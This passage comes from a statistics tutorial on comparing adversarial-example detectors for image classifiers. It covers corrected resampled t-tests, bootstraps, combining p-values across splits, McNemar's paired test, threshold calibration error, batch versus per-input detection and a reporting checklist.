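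### The resampled t-test

Detectors that learn from examples add another problem, because each split also trains a new detector. Suppose someone divides a dataset at random into a training part and a test part, trains two detectors, and records the difference d between their detection rates. After K such splits, the obvious test is an ordinary t-test on the K differences:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s / \sqrt{K}}$$

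Here d̄ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. This formula assumes that the differences are independent, but the splits reuse the same examples. Even if the two methods are equally good in general, one will usually do slightly better on this particular dataset. As K grows, d̄ settles at that small difference while s/√K shrinks towards zero, so with enough splits almost any two detectors will look significantly different.

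Thomas Dietterich warned in 1998 that this test finds differences too often. In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction that adds the ratio of test size to training size:

$$t_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\bar{d}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

The extra term follows from the variance formula above. The variance between splits, s², estimates σ² − τ because it isn't affected by anything all the splits have in common. If the correlation between two splits is ρ = τ/σ², the variance of the average is s²(1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)). Nadeau and Bengio assumed that ρ equals the share of the data used for testing, which turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n_test/n_train.

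With 100 half-and-half splits, the ordinary standard error is 0.1 s and the corrected one is √1.01 s, about ten times as large. A t-value of 5 becomes 0.5. If Nadeau and Bengio's assumption about ρ is right, the uncorrected test has these false-positive rates at a nominal 5%, where a false positive means declaring two equally good methods different:

| Splits | Share used for testing | Corrected standard error ÷ ordinary one | False-positive rate without correction |
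| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 50 | 10% | 2.6 | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5 | 57% |
| 100 | 50% | 10.0 | 84% |

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 splits, a tenth of the data used for testing, an average difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 (p = 0.000055), while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 (p = 0.091). Even with unlimited splits, the corrected t could not rise above 1.88 if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

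More data does help. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which compares models that predict cognition from brain scans, points out that the corrected statistic grows with the square root of the number of people scanned. When comparing detectors, the equivalent is the number of separate images.

O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is approximately right only when the correlation between two splits equals the test share. The two are equal in large samples if the training procedure minimises the same error that the researchers report. Detectors are rarely trained to maximise their detection rate at a fixed FPR, so the corrected standard error could be too large or too small. A perfect formula isn't available either. Eve and colleagues note that Nadeau and Bengio proved that no estimator built from sums, squares and products of the individual test errors is unbiased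 in general.

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) compares its method with several others, including both versions of this t-test and Dietterich's 5×2 test, which repeats two-fold cross-validation five times.

### Bootstrapping the image pool

The Nadeau–Bengio correction suits experiments that train the detectors again on every random split. It doesn't suit USAD's experiments, which draw batches from a fixed pool and train nothing, so there is no training size to put in the formula. A bootstrap of the image pool is more appropriate:

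1. Draw 500 images with replacement from the 500 in the pool, and keep each clean image together with its attacked version.
2. Run the full series of batches on this new pool, without putting two copies of an image in the same batch.
3. Repeat this about 200 times and take the standard deviation of the resulting detection rates.

The standard deviation includes variation from both the choice of images and the drawing of batches. Copies are excluded because repeated images distort kernel statistics, as in the earlier bootstrap example. If the attack produced several versions of each image, the bootstrap should draw original images and keep all versions of each one together.

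With 1,000 batches per pool, the bootstrap requires 200,000 tests. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.77 seconds per USAD test on ImageNet, so this would take about 43 hours, or considerably less if the program stores the image features and their covariances. Using 200 batches per pool would take about nine hours. Drawing fewer batches would add some noise, but with a pool of 500 images, the choice of images would still be the main source of noise.

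The bootstrap still treats the classifier and the attack as fixed, so measuring the variation they cause requires training new classifiers and rerunning the attack. Testing 200 batches from each of five attack runs would be more informative than testing 1,000 batches from one run.

### Choosing the best split

Reporting only the best of ten splits inflates the FPR, just as reporting the best of ten kernel settings does. At α = 0.05, the FPR would rise to about 40% if the splits were independent. Splits of the same dataset are not independent, and if their test statistics are roughly normal with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the FPR is about 25%, still five times the nominal level.

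Detection rates have the same problem. With ten seeds of 100 batches each and a true rate of 50%, the best seed will score about 7.7 points above the average seed by chance, even if all the batches are independent. That is more than USAD's 4.5-point gain over equal weighting. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all their seeds.

Researchers can select favorable splits without intending to cheat. They may suspect an unlucky split after a disappointing result and try another, but few do that after a good result. Fixing the full list of seeds in advance prevents this selection.

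### Combining p-values from several splits

Some tests, such as SAMMD, split the data themselves, so their p-values depend on the split. Repeating the split and combining the p-values makes the decision more stable. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) adds that combining splits can often recover some of the power lost by splitting.

The p-values from different splits depend on each other in unknown ways, which rules out Fisher's method. But some simple rules work under any dependence:

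- **The smallest p-value times the number of splits.** This is the Bonferroni method.
- **Twice the median.** *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) derives this from a more general rule by Rüger.
- **Twice the mean.**

The rule for the median has a short proof. If twice the median is at most α, at least half of the p-values are at most α/2. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value is that small with probability at most α/2, so the expected share of such p-values is also at most α/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this share reaches one half is at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α. The proof does not require the splits to be independent.

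The proof for the mean is similar. Each p-value gets a score of 2 − 2p/α if p is below α, and zero otherwise. Under the null hypothesis, the expected score is at most α. If twice the mean p-value is at most α, the average score is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most α.

Suppose ten splits give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.024, 0.030, 0.038, 0.047, 0.062, 0.110 and 0.240. Seven of the ten are below 0.05, but the three rules disagree:

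| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 10 × 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Twice the median | 2 × 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Twice the mean | 2 × 0.0584 | 0.117 |

Only Bonferroni leads to an alarm at the 5% level. The tester therefore has to choose the rule before looking at the p-values, since picking the most favourable rule afterwards is another form of selection. The median is probably the best default, because a single extreme p-value barely affects it.

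Using twice the mean of the p-values keeps the test valid under any dependence between them, but it lowers the detection rate. If all the splits give the same p-value, doubling it turns a 5% test into a 2.5% test. In the earlier worked example, this would reduce detector A's detection rate from 64% to 52%. If the p-values are nearly independent, the FPR falls far below 5%. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the factor of 2 cannot be reduced by any rule that ignores the order of the p-values, even when they are exchangeable, as p-values from random splits are.

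*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) criticises median rules because they guard against the worst possible dependence between splits, and proposes a test that accounts for the actual dependence. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) uses subsamples of the data to estimate how the combined p-value behaves, and applies this to MMD permutation tests with 1,000 observations. Both approaches rely on large samples, so they offer little assurance for a batch of 50.

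For a batch test, an exact alternative is to average the statistic over, say, ten random splits and repeat all ten, including any kernel training, for each shuffle. This makes doubling unnecessary, but with 999 shuffles it requires training 10,000 kernels, which is practical only if training is very fast.

### What repeated splits are good for

Five hundred attacked images make only ten separate batches of 50, which give a standard error of 16 points at a detection rate of 50%. Drawing many overlapping batches gets more information from the same images and reduces the standard error to about 9 points in the model used earlier. It would be a mistake to report 1.6 points, the standard error for 1,000 independent batches, because batches that share images are not independent.

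Repeated splits are even more useful when each one trains a new model. Eve and colleagues measured how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of many splits. In simulations, 200 splits matched a test set 5 to 15 times as large, depending on the learning method. On real data, 20 splits matched one up to about 11 times as large. The approximation behind the Nadeau–Bengio correction would predict only about four times for 20 splits with a fifth of the data used for testing. But Eve and colleagues' measure leaves out variation from training, so it doesn't show that the correction is too strict for comparing training methods.

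O'Connell and Speiser show that purely random splits add noise because they use some examples more often than others, while K-fold cross-validation tests every example equally often. Batches can be balanced in the same way. A researcher can shuffle the 500 images, cut them into ten batches, and repeat this 100 times, rather than drawing 1,000 batches independently. Each image then appears in exactly 100 batches, whereas with independent draws most images would appear in between 81 and 119. This reduces the noise from drawing batches without requiring more batches, but it doesn't change the uncertainty that comes from using only these 500 images.

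Repeated splits can also show which images cause the errors. If the batches that a detector misses tend to contain the same few images, the attack on those images probably works differently. Some clean inputs can also cause repeated false alarms, as some events did in the physics study. Averaging over all the batches hides these patterns, so it helps to record which images were in each batch along with the verdict.

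## Comparing two calibrated detectors and reporting the result

A fair comparison runs both detectors on the same inputs, with thresholds that nobody can adjust once the attack results are known:

1. Freeze both detectors, and write down the target FPR, the calibration rule and the attacks.
2. Set both thresholds with the same rule on the same calibration set.
3. Run both detectors on the same check set and record every verdict.
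4. Attack a separate set of images and run both detectors on the same attacked images.
5. Compare the detection rates.

Testing both detectors on the same inputs removes a lot of noise, because an unusually difficult set of attacked images lowers both detection rates but changes the gap between them much less. Fixing the thresholds first prevents anyone from choosing the FPR that favors their preferred detector.

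Wan and Yang compared VoteAlign with seven other detectors in much this way. All eight used the same calibration images, clean test images and saved attacks, and each clean image stayed in the same part of the data as its attacked version. The detection rates count only attacks that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. For 40-step PGD, that left every detector with the same 3,066 attacks from 5,000 source images.

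### A paired test on 1,000 attacked inputs

Suppose A and B, both set to 5% FPR, judge the same 1,000 attacked inputs:

| | B catches it | B misses it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catches it | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| A misses it | 60 | 250 | 310 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

A catches 69% and B catches 66%. The 850 inputs on which they agree can't show which is better. That leaves 150 inputs that only one of them caught. If the detectors were equally good, each of these would be as likely to fall to A as to B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* (2026) uses to compare language models that act as judges, measures how far the split is from even:

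$$z = \frac{90 - 60}{\sqrt{90 + 60}} = 2.45$$

This gives p ≈ 0.014, or about 0.018 with the exact binomial version of the test. An unpaired test, which treats the two rates as coming from separate sets of 1,000 inputs, gives p ≈ 0.15. The standard error of the gap is 1.2 points with pairing and 2.1 points without it.

The two detection rates don't determine the paired result. With totals of 690 and 660, the number of inputs that only A caught could be anywhere from 30 to 340. If A catches everything B catches plus 30 more, p is about 0.000000002. If the detectors overlap as little as possible, they disagree on 650 inputs and p is 0.24. So a paper should publish the number of inputs caught by both detectors, only A, only B, and neither, or better, each detector's verdict on every input.

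The exception is when both rates are close to 100%. Against 40-step PGD, VoteAlign missed one attack and the next best detector, TTP, missed 136. So VoteAlign caught at least 135 attacks that TTP missed, and TTP caught at most one that VoteAlign missed, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Several comparisons need a correction such as Bonferroni's. Someone comparing two detectors on five attacks would require p below 0.01 for each.

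### When the achieved false-positive rates differ

Medical researchers often apply McNemar's test twice, once to people with a disease and once to people without it. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing two diagnostic tests on the same patients, treats this as the traditional approach. The equivalent here is to run McNemar's test on the check set as well.

Suppose the check set has 10,000 clean images. Both detectors flag 240 of them, only A flags another 330, and only B flags another 220. A's FPR is 5.7% and B's is 4.6%. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.000003, so the thresholds differ in strictness, even though both were calibrated on the same set with the same 5% target.

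Comparing detectors at slightly different false-positive rates (FPRs) can reverse their ranking. If detector A catches 69% of attacks at 5.7% FPR and detector B catches 66% at 4.6%, A appears to lead by three points. Under the normal model from the earlier worked examples, A would catch 66.7% at 5% FPR and B would catch 67.5%, which puts A about one point behind.

The thresholds need resetting here, though they could have stayed as they were if A had caught more attacks with the lower FPR. It is probably best to merge the calibration set and the check set and set both thresholds again on the merged set, because keeping the original calibration images gives a larger set and therefore more accurate thresholds.

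If the thresholds are reset using the old check set, that set becomes calibration data, and measuring the new FPRs requires fresh clean images. If none are available, researchers can still compare detection rates at the new thresholds, but they should describe 5% as a target, not a measured rate. They should also write down the rule for resetting thresholds before running any attacks. Otherwise, they might reset the thresholds only when they dislike the first result.

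### How threshold error changes the detection rate

McNemar's test treats both thresholds as fixed. That is right for an operator choosing between two frozen detectors whose FPRs are already known. But a paper usually makes the broader claim that A catches more attacks than B at 5% FPR, and the thresholds achieve that rate only approximately.

With 1,000 calibration images, the achieved FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, as the Beta distribution showed earlier. How much this matters depends on the slope of the ROC curve. In the normal model with separation d, the slope is

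$$\frac{dD}{d\alpha} = e^{\,d z_\alpha - d^2/2}$$

For d = 2 and α = 5%, the slope is 3.6. An FPR error of 0.7 points therefore moves the detection rate by about 2.5 points, nearly the whole gap between A and B. At 1% FPR, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points, but the slope rises to 14, so the detection rate moves by about 4.4 points.

Some of this error cancels when both detectors use the same calibration set, because an unusual set tends to push both thresholds the same way. How much cancels depends on whether the detectors flag the same clean images. For the three-point gap above:

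| Calibration images | Share of one detector's false alarms that the other also raises | Standard error of the gap (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds treated as exact | – | 1.2 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 5% (chance) | 3.6 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1.4 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 calibration images, attacking more inputs would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the thresholds. When Wan and Yang recalibrated VoteAlign at a target FPR of 0.1%, increasing the calibration set from 3,000 to 10,000 images narrowed the range of detection rates by 92%.

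### A bootstrap for both kinds of error

The table relies on the normal model. A bootstrap gives the same kind of answer from the actual scores:

1. Draw a new calibration set, with replacement, from the original one. Use the same draw for both detectors.
2. Reset both thresholds on it with the original rule.
3. Draw source images, with replacement, from those that were attacked. Take every attacked version of each one, and again use the same draw for both detectors.
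4. Record the difference between the two detection rates.
5. Repeat at least 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form a 95% interval.

This procedure needs only stored scores, so it takes seconds. In the example with 1,000 calibration images, where the detectors share half their false alarms, the interval would run from about −2 to 8 points. If the calibration images come in groups, such as frames of one video, step 1 should draw whole groups.

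The parts of this procedure are well established. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) describes a bootstrap interval by Zhou and Qin that allows for error in the threshold as well as in the detection rate. *pROC*, a software package for comparing ROC curves, rebuilds both curves from the same resampled data in each bootstrap round. By default it resamples the two classes separately, as steps 1 and 3 do.

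Step 3 matters when one image has several attacked versions. Suppose the 1,000 attacked inputs are four versions each of 250 images, and each detector gives the same verdict on all four versions of an image. Then there are only 250 separate results, and the p-value from McNemar's test should be 0.22, not 0.014. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an AI system with an emergency physician on chest X-rays. When it pools several findings per patient, it resamples whole patients for the same reason.

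Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, used a paired bootstrap to compare face recognition systems. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 92.2% of genuine pairs of photos and FaceNet accepted 91.4%, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. But the bootstrap resampled pairs, and one person could supply up to 2,000 of the 59,489 genuine pairs. Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge that this can understate the variance and that someone should check the result by resampling people. Until then, the 0.8-point gap seems less certain than their interval suggests.

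The bootstrap is also unreliable in two cases. The first is when a detector catches every attack in the sample. It then catches every attack in every resample too, so the interval for its detection rate has zero width. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that bootstrap intervals for one kind of matching error cover the true rate too rarely when that rate is near the edge of its range. The exact binomial interval is better there, as long as the inputs are independent. The second case is when the threshold is the highest calibration score, as it is for a target of 0.1% with 1,000 images. About 63% of the resamples contain that image and give the same threshold, so the bootstrap can't measure the threshold error properly, and the only good remedy is more clean data.

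### Comparing a per-input detector with a batch test

A 5% FPR per input and a 5% FPR per batch are very different. If a per-input detector flags 5% of clean inputs independently, the chance of at least one flag in a clean batch of 50 is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$$

If a batch counted as detected whenever it contained a flagged input, the per-input detector would therefore have a batch detection rate of at least 92%, even if it couldn't tell attacks from clean inputs at all.

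One solution is to require more flags. A clean batch has 2.5 flags on average, and six or more occur in 3.8% of batches. (Five or more occur in 10%, so six is the lowest count that keeps the batch FPR below 5%.) Another is to keep the one-flag rule but make the threshold stricter. A per-input FPR of about 0.1% gives a batch FPR of 5%. For a detector with separation 2, the two rules give these rates:

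| Attacks in a batch of 50 | Six flags at 5% per input | One flag at 0.1% per input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (batch FPR) | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7% | 18% |
| 5 | 47% | 55% |
| 10 | 93% | 79% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The stricter threshold works better than the count when attacks are rare but worse when they are common, so evaluators need to fix the rule, the batch size and the share of attacks in advance.

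Both rules are sensitive to threshold error. With 1,000 calibration images, the per-input FPR could easily be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.4%, which would put the batch FPR between 1% and 10% under the six-flag rule. Related clean images make this worse because their flags tend to occur together. It is safer to set the required count on whole clean batches or to run a permutation test on the per-input scores. The permutation test is the fairest comparison because it calibrates the per-input detector in the same way as the batch test.

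Converting a batch test into a per-input detector is harder. Zhou and colleagues show that VD and PCD, the two components of USAD, are sums with one term per query, so the queries in a flagged batch can be ranked by how much each contributed. This ranking has no per-input FPR guarantee. Zhou and colleagues see the two kinds of detector as complementary, with a batch test flagging suspicious batches and a per-input detector then looking for individual attacks within them. On 10,000 clean inputs, using both at a 5% FPR would flag about ten batches and then about 25 inputs within them, compared with 500 inputs for the per-input detector alone. The real number would probably be somewhat higher than 25, since the flagged batches are unusual. The combination also misses any attack that either stage misses.

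### USAD against PFD

Zhou and colleagues compared USAD with the per-input detector PFD, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*. PFD is a neural network that learns to tell clean images from images with artificial noise. The noise imitates a simple attack such as FGSM, with random variations so that the network can also recognise attacks it wasn't trained on.

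The comparison used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker had access to the detector and spent 200 steps on each image, trying to fool the classifier, evade the detector and keep the change small. PFD detected 0.0% of the attacked images. PCD detected 41.5% of batches of 50, and USAD detected 44.8%.

USAD and PCD ran at a nominal FPR of 5% per batch, but Zhou and colleagues don't give a threshold or an FPR for PFD. Neither do Wang and colleagues, who report only AUROC. A detection rate near zero would mean little if PFD's threshold flagged one clean image in 10,000, but it would be remarkable at 5% FPR, because random flagging would catch 5% of the attacks. In that case, the attack must have changed the images so that PFD scores them as cleaner than ordinary clean images.

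The percentages also count different things. Under the six-flag rule, a per-input detector that caught 11% of attacked images at 5% FPR would flag about 45% of fully adversarial batches of 50, so USAD's 44.8% is roughly equivalent to 11% on single images. That is still better than 0%, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures.

Wang and colleagues had tested PFD against attackers with access to the detector and found an average AUROC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10. Under the normal model, that corresponds to catching about 60% of attacks at 5% FPR. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 200-step attack may have been much stronger than Wang and colleagues' standard attacks, which took ten steps within a fixed budget.

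Zhou and colleagues conclude that USAD is substantially more robust than PFD. Their experiment shows only that an attack can evade PFD completely at some threshold, while USAD retains some ability to detect a similar attack. To support the stronger conclusion, they would need to report PFD's FPR on clean CIFAR-10 images and run a permutation test on its scores for the same batches of 50. That test could detect the attack where PFD's threshold misses it, because a batch of images that all look unusually clean also differs from the reference set.

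### Attackers who know the detector

Calibration on clean data limits false alarms whatever the attacker does, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch adversarial examples. The threshold depends only on clean scores, and an attacker who knows the detector can look for adversarial examples that score below that threshold.

In USAD's own results, the detection rate varied widely with the attack. With batches of 50 and the same nominal 5% FPR, USAD detected every batch from a PGD attack designed to keep USAD's statistic low, but only 44.8% of batches from the Carlini–Wagner version of that attack. A better attack could reduce the second figure further.

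An attacker's knowledge of the detector can also change which detector looks better. With ten images per batch, VD fell from 100% to 19% when the attacker targeted it, which put it behind PCD, which fell only from 49% to 39% when targeted. After comparing detectors on shared attacks, an evaluator therefore has to attack each one separately, with the same budget and effort. The attacked images will differ between detectors, but the comparison can still be paired if both attacks start from the same source images.

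### What to report

For biometrics, the standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 already requires error rates at stated operating points, with an interval for every value, and Ahmed and Imtiaz turn it into a short checklist. A report comparing adversarial example detectors should state:

- whether each verdict concerns one input or a batch, with the batch size and the share of adversarial inputs
- the target FPR, the calibration rule, the number of calibration or reference examples and, for a batch test, the number of shuffles
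- the achieved FPR of each detector, as a count of alarms out of a number of clean trials, with an interval and the source of the clean data
- the attacks, their budgets and number of steps, which attacks counted as successful, and what the attacker knew about each detector
- how many attacked inputs both detectors caught, only A caught, only B caught and neither caught
- the difference in detection rates with an interval, and what the interval covers (attacked images, thresholds, retraining)
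- when the thresholds were fixed, and how many detectors, settings and splits the authors tried
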